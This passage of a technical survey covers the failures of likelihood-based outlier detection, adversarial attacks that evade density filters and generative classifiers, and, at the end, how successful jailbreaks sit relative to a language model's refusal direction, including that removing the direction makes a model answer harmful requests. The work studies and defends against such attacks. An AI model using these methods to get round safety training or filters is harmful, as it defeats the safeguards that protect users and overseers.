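Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption failed a test that looked easy. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained a generative model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 image. Similarly, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

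The house-number images had higher likelihoods as a group, so the higher average was not caused by outliers. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, so the reversal occurred in only one direction.

Glow maps each image reversibly to a point in a space where the density is a standard normal distribution. The image's density is the density at that point multiplied by a factor for how much the map stretches the space around the image. Images of house numbers were mapped to slightly less probable points, but the stretching factor outweighed this. Nalisnick and colleagues then made the factor the same for every image, and house numbers still scored higher. The simplicity of the images seems to matter a great deal. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based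 generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, and house numbers have large smooth areas.

Newer image models have not removed the problem. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching, a method that learns a smooth path between random noise and images. With CIFAR-10 as the allowed set and house numbers as outliers, likelihood had an AUROC of 10.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reversal may occur mainly in certain kinds of data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tables of measurements.

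### Typical sets

In a high-dimensional normal distribution, an input can have a high density and still be unlike any sample. If the distribution covers 1,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every measurement is 0. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so a sample lies about √1000, or 31.6, from the centre. Roughly 96% of samples lie at a distance between 30 and 33, and fewer than one in a million lie within 28.

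The density of a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times higher at the centre than at distance 31.6. But the probability of landing in a region also depends on its volume, and the volume within a distance r of the centre is proportional to r¹⁰⁰⁰, so very little volume is near the centre. A density threshold with α = 5% blocks everything more than about 32.8 from the centre but admits the centre, even though a sample has almost no chance of landing near it.

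The typical set consists of inputs whose log density is close to the average, which here means a thin shell around 31.6. A typicality test admits x if

|log p(x) − m| ≤ ε

where m is the average of log p(x) over allowed examples and ε is a tolerance. It blocks the centre because the density there is too high.

The density in this example is exactly right, so even a perfect model can admit inputs unlike anything in the allowed set. Glow may have failed for a different reason, though. Bomatter and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath rejected the typical-set explanation in 2021 and attributed the failures to errors in the models' estimates.

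### The same inputs in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that better estimates would not be enough, because a density depends on how one chooses to record the inputs. Suppose the allowed set consists of cubes with edges of up to 5 cm, and that an edge of length s has density 2s/25. A developer could record each cube by its edge, the area of one face or its volume. Any of these numbers determines the other two, so the choice doesn't affect which cubes are allowed. It does affect the density. If an invertible function f turns one record x into another, the new density q is

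q(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

because stretching the scale spreads the same probability over a greater length.

| Recorded quantity | Density for a cube with edge s | Cubes blocked at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, s | 2s/25 | edges under 1.12 cm |
| Face area, s² | 1/25 | no threshold separates them |
| Volume, s³ | 2/(75s) | edges over 4.87 cm |

One developer blocks the smallest cubes and another blocks the largest, though both know the distribution perfectly. A typicality test doesn't help when cubes are measured by face area either, because every cube then has exactly the average log density.

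Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, one change of coordinates can make any continuous distribution uniform, and another can rank its points by density in any order. For photographs, the coordinates might be raw pixel values, a compressed format or features from another network. Someone may have good reasons to prefer one of these, but those reasons come from knowledge about the task that the density doesn't contain. Le Lan and Dinh want developers to state such assumptions openly.

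Their argument concerns continuous inputs. A string of text has a probability rather than a density, and an invertible recoding doesn't change that probability. The problem with typical sets still applies to text, though. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That series is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular series with 600 heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. Perplexity filters block text to which a language model assigns low probability, so they would not block text that is too predictable.

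### Repairs and their assumptions

A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second, background model p₀:

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains the background model p₀ on corrupted copies of the allowed examples, in which each value has a fixed chance of changing to a random one. If the corruption destroys the content but keeps general features such as the background, subtracting p₀'s log-density from the main model's removes what the two models share. A change of coordinates also cancels, because it divides both densities by the same factor. The method doubles the running time, and its result depends on the choice of p₀, because it in effect tests whether x looks more like an allowed input or like one particular alternative. A simpler version, the complexity correction, replaces the background model with the size of the compressed image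 file.

Typicality tests assume that disallowed inputs have unusual log densities. Density of States Estimation (DoSE) extends this assumption to several quantities the model computes. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) trains several models and penalises inputs on which their likelihoods differ, assuming that the differences are largest for unfamiliar inputs.

SITN, a method proposed by Bomatter and colleagues, tests membership without using the likelihood. A flow should map an allowed image to a point whose coordinates look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN checks whether the coordinates have the right spread and shape and whether they are correlated. This assumes that the flow turns allowed images into noise of this kind, but it often fails to do so when an image has a large uniform background.

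Bomatter and colleagues compared these methods on flow-matching models. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the allowed set named first. CelebA is a dataset of celebrities' faces.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 10.5 | 49.6 | 98.0 | 17.9 |
| Complexity correction | 78.2 | 61.5 | 72.9 | 7.7 |
| WAIC | 33.2 | 45.0 | 74.5 | 44.9 |
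| Typicality | 79.0 | 42.1 | 95.4 | 65.6 |
| DoSE | 80.2 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 77.6 |
| SITN | 94.6 | 67.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The complexity correction fixes the best-known failure but worsens another. Typicality does worse than random guessing when CIFAR-10 is the allowed set and faces are the outliers, because the likelihoods of the two datasets overlap. SITN does best in all four columns, but its designers ran the comparison.

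Diffusion models offer other scores. A common one is the distance between an input and the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy copy. This score is useful only if the model reconstructs allowed inputs more accurately than disallowed ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that this can fail even with an ideal denoiser. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the allowed inputs are −1 and +1, equally common, and a disallowed input is 0. Heavy noise makes the two allowed values hard to distinguish, so the denoiser minimises its expected squared error by returning a value close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for both allowed inputs and almost 0 for the disallowed one.

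DUO therefore also measures how sensitive the network's internal features are to small changes in the noisy input. In the example, the denoiser's output changes fastest around 0, where a slight shift favours one allowed value over the other. Across 12 pairs of image datasets, Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.7% for DUO, compared with 81.7% for a reconstruction method called DDPM-OOD, 70.1% for typicality and 58.4% for a diffusion model's likelihood. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the slope and curvature of the log density and checks how common the resulting value is among allowed examples. It averaged 75.6% in the same comparison.

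The results behind these averages vary widely. DUO separated faces from house numbers perfectly, but it scored only 54.4% when the allowed set was CIFAR-100 and the outliers were faces, and 65.7% when the outliers were CIFAR-10 images. How the data is prepared can also distort such tests. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector that scored 99.9% on CIFAR-10 against CelebA when its designers enlarged the smaller images, and 50.2% when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging images blurs them, which makes the two datasets trivial to tell apart.

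### Attackers who raise the likelihood

Images of house numbers were not designed to fool Glow, but an attacker can deliberately search for inputs that a detector accepts. Good results on a fixed set of outliers are therefore weak evidence of security. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) instead tests a detector by searching an image generator's outputs for the outlier that the detector rates as most normal.

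Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, changed each pixel value in an image of random noise by at most 8/255 to raise the image's likelihood under Glow. The image still looked like noise, but it reached 4.2 bits per dimension, close to the average of 3.4 for CIFAR-10 test images.

An attacker can also get allowed images blocked by lowering their likelihood. Changes of at most 1/255 raised the average for test images from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension (higher means less likely), and changes of 8/255 raised it to 2 million. When Pope and colleagues trained Glow on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the average under changes of 8/255 fell to 5.9. A membership test would also need to resist attacks that raise the likelihood.

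Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a density filter as protection for an image classifier. Their generative model, a PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones, and gave CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.02 bits per dimension. A threshold of 4.68 wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary images and caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made without regard to the filter. Uesato and colleagues then changed the attack to minimise

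J(x) − λ log p(x)

where J(x) is lower the more strongly the classifier favours a wrong answer, and λ sets the weight on likelihood. The filter caught none of the new examples, which had higher likelihoods than the original images.

This is direct evidence against the claim that a model of the allowed set would flag the inputs attackers find, at least when the model is used only for a density threshold. The threshold left an average image about 5,100 bits of room (1.66 bits per value times 3,072 values). Because log p(x) is a sum over all pixel values, an attacker can also offset an improbable change in one place by making other pixels more predictable.

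Evidence on newer scores is mixed. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studied a related task, recognising AI-generated images, and found that adversarial changes of up to 8/255 reduced the accuracy of three reconstruction-based detectors to nearly 0%. By contrast, *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that its detector of faulty products remained robust under adaptive attacks, including one that averaged over the detector's random noise. Detectors without a generative model can be just as fragile. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), the AUROC of a score based on a classifier's uncertainty fell from 89.88% to 13.77% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker altered the outliers.

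### When allowed and disallowed inputs overlap

Even a perfect estimate of the density of allowed inputs in well-chosen coordinates can't show whether an input is disallowed if both kinds occur in the same region. In the example with two normal distributions, the allowed density at x = −0.1 is 0.066. If the two classes are equally common, 40% of the inputs at that point are disallowed. If disallowed inputs make up 1% of traffic, the share is 0.7%, and if they never occur near −0.1, it is zero. The allowed density is 0.066 in all three cases because it depends only on allowed inputs.

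Estimating the share also requires the density of disallowed inputs and how common they are. Bayes' rule then combines these quantities, as in a generative classifier. Knowing the share still doesn't separate allowed from disallowed inputs at −0.1. When the classes are equally common, admitting all inputs at −0.1 is wrong 40% of the time and blocking them all is wrong 60% of the time. Getting the error rate below 40% requires information that x leaves out, such as who owns the locked car in the earlier example.

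## Whether generative image classifiers resist adversarial examples

Generative classifiers compare classes, which a density threshold does not do. Researchers have tested generative classifiers' resistance to attack mainly on images of objects and digits, where they agree on how to measure the size of a change.

### From class densities to a label

Developers train either a separate model of p(x|y) for each class y or a single model that takes the class as an input. To classify an image x, they compute log p(x|y) + log p(y) for every class and use Bayes' rule to convert these scores into probabilities.

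If cats and dogs are equally common, an image with a log density of −7,000 as a cat and −7,005 as a dog is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be a cat as a dog. The classifier therefore labels it "cat" with 99.3% confidence. Log densities of −9,000 and −9,005 would give the same result, because the confidence depends only on the difference between them. That difference is small relative to the log densities themselves, so an error of 0.1% in one of them can reverse the decision.

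### What stands in for the likelihood

Most modern generative models can't compute p(x|y) exactly, so the classifier relies on an approximation. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built the classifiers in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* from variational autoencoders. Such a model draws a short list of random numbers, the code z, and then draws an image that depends on z. The exact likelihood is a sum over all possible codes, which nobody can compute. A second network, the encoder q(z|x,y), therefore proposes codes that could have produced the image, and training maximises a lower bound:

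log p(x, y) ≥ average over z from q of [ log p(x, z, y) − log q(z | x, y) ]

The classifier compares p(x, y) = p(x|y)·p(y) across classes. At test time, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma estimated it with 10 codes per class, or 100 for a ten-class problem. The estimate can fall short of the true value by a different amount for each class, and this difference alone can change the label. Training tightens the bound only for images paired with their correct labels, but classification also requires a score for every wrong label.

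A diffusion model offers another substitute. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add random noise ε to the image and have the network predict that noise, given a class y. Their classifier picks the class that gives the smallest prediction error, using the approximation

log p(x|y) ≈ − average over t and ε of [ wₜ · ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² ]

where xₜ is the image at noise level t, ε_θ is the network's prediction and wₜ is a weight for that noise level. If the class is right, it should help the network to separate the picture from the noise.

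With K classes and T noise levels, this takes K × T runs of the network per image. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer so that one run predicts the noise for all classes, reducing the total to T. Using fewer noise levels barely affected accuracy on ordinary images but significantly reduced accuracy under attack, so the classifier needs the extra runs to stay robust.

Another way to save computation is to drop unlikely classes early. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes how Alexander Li and colleagues did this in 2023. They tried 25 noise samples for every class, then 250 more for each of the best five. With one network run per sample, this takes 1,500 runs for ten classes and 26,250 for a thousand. A safety classifier with two classes would largely avoid the extra computation that many classes require.

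Chen, Inouye and Gao used an autoregressive model, which converts an image into 680 discrete tokens and predicts them in stages, from coarse to fine. The likelihood of the tokens is the product of their predicted probabilities, so the model can compute it in one run per class. On 100 classes of ImageNet, their improved version came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 1/89 of the computation. However, noise that hardly changed an image's appearance changed 69% of its tokens, so they had to average the likelihood over several noisy copies to stabilise it.

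### Why adversarial examples should be improbable

The case for robustness rests on the "off-manifold" conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold, the thin part of image space that natural images fill. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until a classifier labels it a dog. If it still looks like a cat, an accurate model of dog images should assign it a very low probability. A generative classifier should therefore resist the attack, or at least reveal it through an unusually low density. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma make an exception for truly ambiguous images.

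A generative classifier labels an altered cat image correctly only if it gives the image a higher density as a cat than as a dog. A low density as a dog doesn't guarantee this, because the density as a cat may be just as low. Maximum-likelihood training raises the density of the training images and, since the total probability is fixed, lowers it elsewhere. But where there are no training images, the training objective barely depends on which of two tiny densities is larger. A generative classifier's boundary may therefore be as poorly constrained away from the data as a discriminative classifier's. The conjecture also doesn't cover errors on the manifold, like those on the concentric spheres.

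Diffusion models have an advantage because they also learn from noisy images, which lie off the manifold. Chen and colleagues argue that this lets the models estimate density accurately across the whole space. They derived the best possible diffusion classifier for a fixed set of images and found that it withstood every attack in their tests. This result only weakly supports their argument, because the set included the test images. The ideal classifier in effect compares an input with stored examples of each class, and a slightly altered test image is still closest to its own original. A diffusion classifier that they trained, rather than derived, correctly classified only 35.94% of attacked images under one standard limit on the size of the alteration.

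### Digits, aeroplanes and frogs

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested the conjecture on MNIST digits and on the aeroplane and frog images from CIFAR-10. In the names of the designs they compared, G stands for "generative", F means that the image depends on both the label y and the code z, and B means that it depends on z alone. The last letter shows whether the model generates z or y first. The table gives accuracy in percent when an attacker with full access to the classifier could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range for digits and 0.1 for photographs. The momentum attack is a version of projected gradient descent that carries over part of each step's direction to the next.

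| Classifier | Digits, projected gradient descent | Digits, momentum attack | Photographs, projected gradient descent | Photographs, momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 8 | 9 | 22 | 15 |
| GBZ | 31 | 5 | 66 | 38 |
| GFY | 6 | 7 | 26 | 16 |
| GBY | 9 | 2 | 25 | 14 |

Fooling these models generally took larger changes than fooling the discriminative networks in the same study, none of which had adversarial training. The digit results are poor compared with those of the certified digit classifier described earlier, which was discriminative and whose proof covered 87% of test images at the larger limit of 0.4. The results for photographs look better, partly because 0.1 is about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, but the task had only two classes.

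GBZ's accuracy on digits is 31% under one attack but 5% under a similar one, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. By that rule, GBZ classifies at most 5% of the digits correctly.

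Some defences only appear to work because they mask the gradient, making it useless to an attacker without moving the boundary. A common symptom is that attacks that don't use the classifier's gradient succeed more often than those that do. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found that they succeeded less often. When they built attacks on a substitute network using only the labels that the classifier returned, the four models still classified between 48% and 69% of the digits correctly. Masked gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though a stronger attack might still exist.

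They also proposed three ways to detect attacks:

- Marginal detection is a density threshold on p(x), summed over all classes.
- Logit detection rejects an input if its density under the predicted class is too low compared with that of training images from the class.
- Divergence detection rejects it if the output probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class.

With thresholds that wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images, the first two methods caught attacks on digits once the changes reached 0.3, which a person could easily see. They missed attacks of 0.1 on photographs, although these changes were visible too. Divergence detection caught more than 95% of digits altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to find the smallest change that works. It caught them because such an attack stops just across the boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low.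 Many of the altered digits were also ambiguous to people.

The attacker in these main tests didn't know about the detectors. A further, adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented this defence and twelve others, substantially reducing the accuracy of every one. Almost all thirteen had already faced adaptive attacks by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques but chose better objectives to optimise. They caution that their results don't prove the underlying ideas worthless.

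Schott and colleagues reported at about the same time that a generative classifier was robust on MNIST. Their method, analysis by synthesis, searches each class separately for a code that reproduces the image well. According to Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, scoring an image under a single class takes thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps, so both using the classifier and attacking it thoroughly require a lot of computation. Handwritten digits are also a favourable case, because a small model can capture nearly everything about them.

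### How little the label is worth

Photographs are much harder to model. Two of the four designs scored below 50% on ordinary images from all ten classes of CIFAR-10. A larger generative model reached 72.4%, compared with 93.59% for a standard discriminative network. One reason, which Chen, Inouye and Gao cite from Fetaya and colleagues (2020), is that a conditional generative model trained by maximum likelihood may make little use of the class it is given.

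A generative image model can improve its training objective only slightly by using the class label. Glow needed about 3.46 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 10,600 bits in total. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to can reduce that total by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. Ignoring the label therefore worsens the training objective by at most 0.03%, and the model could gain more by predicting grass or sky better. For two equally common classes, such as allowed and disallowed, the label can reduce the total by at most one bit per input on average.

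Developers can add a term to the training objective that rewards correct classification, which makes training partly discriminative. They can also model features instead of pixels. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma trained a generative classifier on features from a layer of the network with 93.59% accuracy, which kept accuracy at about 90% and improved resistance to the attacks they tried. But an attacker can still alter those features by making small changes to the image, as with Deep SVDD.

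In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) used a similar design without adversarial training. They report more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.05, and about 50% at 0.1. They tested it with the single-step gradient attack and 30 steps of projected gradient descent, neither of which is tailored to the defence. They say they measured perturbations in the second attack by straight-line distance. If so, 0.1 is a fifth of the 0.5 limit that other researchers commonly use. These figures are weak evidence of robustness, because a closely related design had already failed against adaptive attacks.

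### Diffusion classifiers under attack

Diffusion models brought generative classifiers close to the accuracy of discriminative ones on photographs. In 2023, Clark and Jaini turned a text-to-image diffusion model into a classifier for categories described in words, but they didn't study adversarial robustness. Chen and colleagues studied it on 512 images from CIFAR-10.

Their full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, has two stages. It first alters the input in five steps to raise its likelihood under the diffusion model, ignoring the class and changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The diffusion classifier then labels the result. The first stage can also prepare images for an ordinary discriminative network, and the table lists that combination separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is for an attack that distorts the image's geometry instead of adding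 noise. SBGC and JEM are earlier generative classifiers.

| Method | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ changes | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training for ℓ₂ changes | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| SBGC | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
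| First stage + discriminative network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

SBGC and JEM both apply Bayes' rule to class densities, yet they have almost no resistance to attack. SBGC uses a model closely related to diffusion but calculates the likelihood differently. The diffusion classifier's better result may therefore come more from averaging the prediction error over many noisy copies of the image, which smooths its score, than from being generative.

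The row for the diffusion classifier alone is the cleanest test of the generative approach, because that classifier had no adversarial training and AutoAttack could use its gradients directly. The gradients hardly varied from run to run, so randomness is unlikely to have protected it. Under the ℓ∞ limit, it was about half as accurate as the network trained against ℓ∞ changes. Under the ℓ₂ limit, it was more accurate than that network but less accurate than the one trained against ℓ₂ changes. The distortion attack didn't fool it on any image, which could mean that it resists such attacks completely or that the attack was badly matched to it.

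Most of the full method's gain over the diffusion classifier alone comes from the first stage. That stage reaches 71.68% under the ℓ∞ limit when combined with a discriminative network, and replacing the network with the diffusion classifier adds only 4 points. The full method beats adversarial training by 4.77 points, while the margin of error on 512 images is nearly 4 points for each figure.

The first stage is also harder to attack correctly. Chen and colleagues found that choosing a random noise level at each step greatly improved robustness compared with using all levels. For the five-step version, they approximated the gradient by treating the first stage as if it left the image unchanged. Because of memory limits, they could compute exact gradients only for a one-step version. Its accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one. The small difference supports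 the approximation, but 69.53% is no better than adversarial training. They also tried an adaptive attack that favoured images with a high likelihood, which did no better than the approximate one. The full method therefore faced adaptive attacks, but its lead over adversarial training depends on the five-step version, which they did not attack with exact gradients.

### What purification shows about randomness

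Purification is a related defence in which a generative model cleans up an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Later evaluations at the same perturbation limit of 8/255 found an accuracy of about 46%, and Chen and colleagues measured 44.53%.

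Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, examined how much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. A diffusion model draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so an attacker optimises against one version of the defence and then faces another. When they used the same noise for the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Attackers usually handle this randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which lowered accuracy only to 59.3%.

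An attacker can't normally predict the noise, so 23.7% is pessimistic for a single attempt. But someone who can submit an input repeatedly gets a new draw each time and needs only one to succeed. The first stage of the Robust Diffusion Classifier also draws random noise, so the same test would help show how much of its robustness depends on luck.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moves an attacked image farther from the original instead of restoring it. After a typical attack, the straight-line distance from the original was 1.08, and purification increased it to 3.64. However, for fixed noise, purification moves neighbouring images closer together. A neighbourhood with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24, making it less likely to cross the classifier's boundary. The shrinking mostly affects changes that lead off the manifold, while changes along it largely remain. The off-manifold conjecture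 may therefore be partly right.

### Later uses of diffusion features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained a small classifier on features from a diffusion model that had been trained without labels. This is a discriminative classifier with generative features, so its results don't test classification by Bayes' rule. One version was 56% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 44.38% under a form of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack normally includes. Accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under any one of its attacks, so something in the evaluation is unreliable. Another version was 40.93% accurate under the same form of projected gradient descent and 5% under AutoAttack.

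Huang and colleagues reported in 2026 that this approach becomes substantially less robust when the attacker averages gradients over random draws. When they fixed the noise in a similar classifier, it resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network but still needed adversarial training to be competitive. They also note that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them. Diffusion classifiers and purification are therefore largely missing from its main leaderboard, where discriminative networks with adversarial training lead.

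### Density models trained on attacks

Yin combined a generative classifier with adversarial training. The method trains one network per class to tell unaltered images of that class from adversarially altered images of the other classes. It then interprets the network's score d_k(x) as a log density with an unknown constant:

log p(x|k) = d_k(x) − log Z_k

The constant Z_k makes the density sum to one. Nobody can compute it, so Yin replaced it with a small correction learned from data, which made almost no difference.

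On CIFAR-10, this classifier correctly classified 72.27% of images attacked with changes of up to 0.5 in straight-line distance, compared with 70.17% for a discriminative network with adversarial training. On unaltered images, it scored 88.12%, compared with the discriminative network's 90.83%. It did better than the discriminative network when changes were large and worse when they were small. The attack was adapted to the method and tried to raise the score of each wrong class separately. Yin chose when to stop training based on performance on the test images, a common practice in the field that tends to make results look slightly better than they are.

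Generative modelling only partly explains this robustness. Each network learned to separate one class from altered examples of the others, so much of the robustness came from adversarial training and examples from outside the class. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including an earlier classifier of the same kind. Yin describes that classifier as ten times the size of a comparable discriminative one and much less accurate under attack.

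### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

The evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts is somewhat better than the evidence that they resist small pixel changes. A shortcut is a feature that happens to predict the label in the training data, like the weather in the story about tanks. Shortcuts can be large and obvious, so avoiding them is a different ability from resisting tiny changes. A discriminative network can stop learning once brightness separates the two kinds of tank, while a generative model also has to account for the tanks' shape. This doesn't guarantee a correct label, because a log density adds up contributions from the whole image, and a large bright sky may outweigh a small tank.

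Chen, Inouye and Gao cite a finding by Alexander Li and colleagues that diffusion classifiers rely less on shortcuts, and other studies which found that these classifiers make errors similar to people's and rely more on shape. But Chen, Inouye and Gao's own autoregressive classifier was less robust than diffusion classifiers when the test images came from a different distribution, so the advantage may be specific to diffusion models rather than shared by generative classifiers in general. Training on noisy images seems to explain part of the advantage. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that discriminative training with similar noise also makes a classifier more sensitive to shape, although it lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data.

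Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is the least well supported of the three benefits. As in the example with two normal distributions, the class probabilities don't indicate whether x is unusual. Using p(x) separately brings back the problems of density thresholds, such as the high likelihood that models assign to images of house numbers. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma acknowledged this failure and suggested also rejecting inputs whose density is too high, but left this for future work.

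## Where successful jailbreaks lie relative to a language model's refusal boundary

A language model with safety training classifies requests into those it refuses and those it answers, and its refusal boundary is the learned boundary between the two. A successful jailbreak is a disallowed request that falls on the answering side. If jailbreaks resemble ordinary adversarial examples, they should lie only just across the boundary. Text has no obvious measure of distance, so researchers mostly measure distances between the model's internal activations.

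### Finding the boundary in a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers.

1. Run the model on two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones.
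2. At a chosen layer, record the activations h of the last token before the answer begins. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) uses this token because its activations combine information from the whole prompt.
3. Fit a linear separator, a score w·h + b that is positive for one group and negative for the other. Researchers call such a separator a probe.
4. For any new prompt, compute (w·h + b)/‖w‖, its signed distance from the probe's boundary.

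There are several ways to choose w. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the two groups, of width 2/‖w‖, while tolerating some errors. The paper cites a theorem that a wider gap means fewer errors on new prompts, and concludes that layers with wide gaps are best for detecting unseen jailbreaks. But theorems of this kind assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, which may not be true when an attacker writes them.

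A simpler method subtracts a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues used this difference to find a single "refusal direction" in each of 13 openly available chat models.

A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can reproduce almost any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, even a random one, so a perfect fit may not reflect any real difference between the prompts. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) dropped two topics from its study of scientific abstracts for this reason, as each had fewer than 4,000 samples. A probe's score is therefore informative only on prompts that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

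### What a probe can show about cause

If a probe passes this test, the activations contain information about the two groups, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses.

*INSEP* (2026), for example, describes a defence that retrains a model so that nobody can find its refusal direction by comparing averages. Afterwards, the estimated direction separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 48.8%. Other classifiers still separated the two groups, including a linear one that allowed for the spread of the activations. The direction used by that linear classifier evidently tracked what the prompts were about, because it had already separated them in the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal.

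A probe that separates refused prompts from answered ones can succeed by detecting that an apology is coming, which reveals little about why the model refuses. This is because the last token's activations help determine the first word of the answer, and refusals tend to start in the same few ways. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) fitted a probe that predicted from these activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, with an AUROC of 97.1% to 97.6% depending on the layer. The probe predicts well, but that doesn't show what caused the activations to differ between successful and failed jailbreaks.

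Testing whether a direction in a model's activations causes refusal requires an intervention. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. When they removed it, the model answered harmful requests and kept its general abilities. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) includes no such intervention, so it calls its own probe, fitted to 240 prompts, "directional evidence, not a causal test". Even a successful intervention shows only that a direction can control refusal, and a particular jailbreak may work in some other way.

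### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could answer a harmful request because its activations don't represent the request as harmful, or because they do but this doesn't trigger a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the harmfulness signal is strongest at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the tokens between the request and the answer. The two are connected, since strengthening the harmfulness signal can also cause a refusal. But some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

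*HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and then in five families of models. In the Llama model, the directions for harm and refusal diverged most in the late layers. Where the two are nearly at right angles, an input can increase activation along one without increasing it along the other, and *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this.

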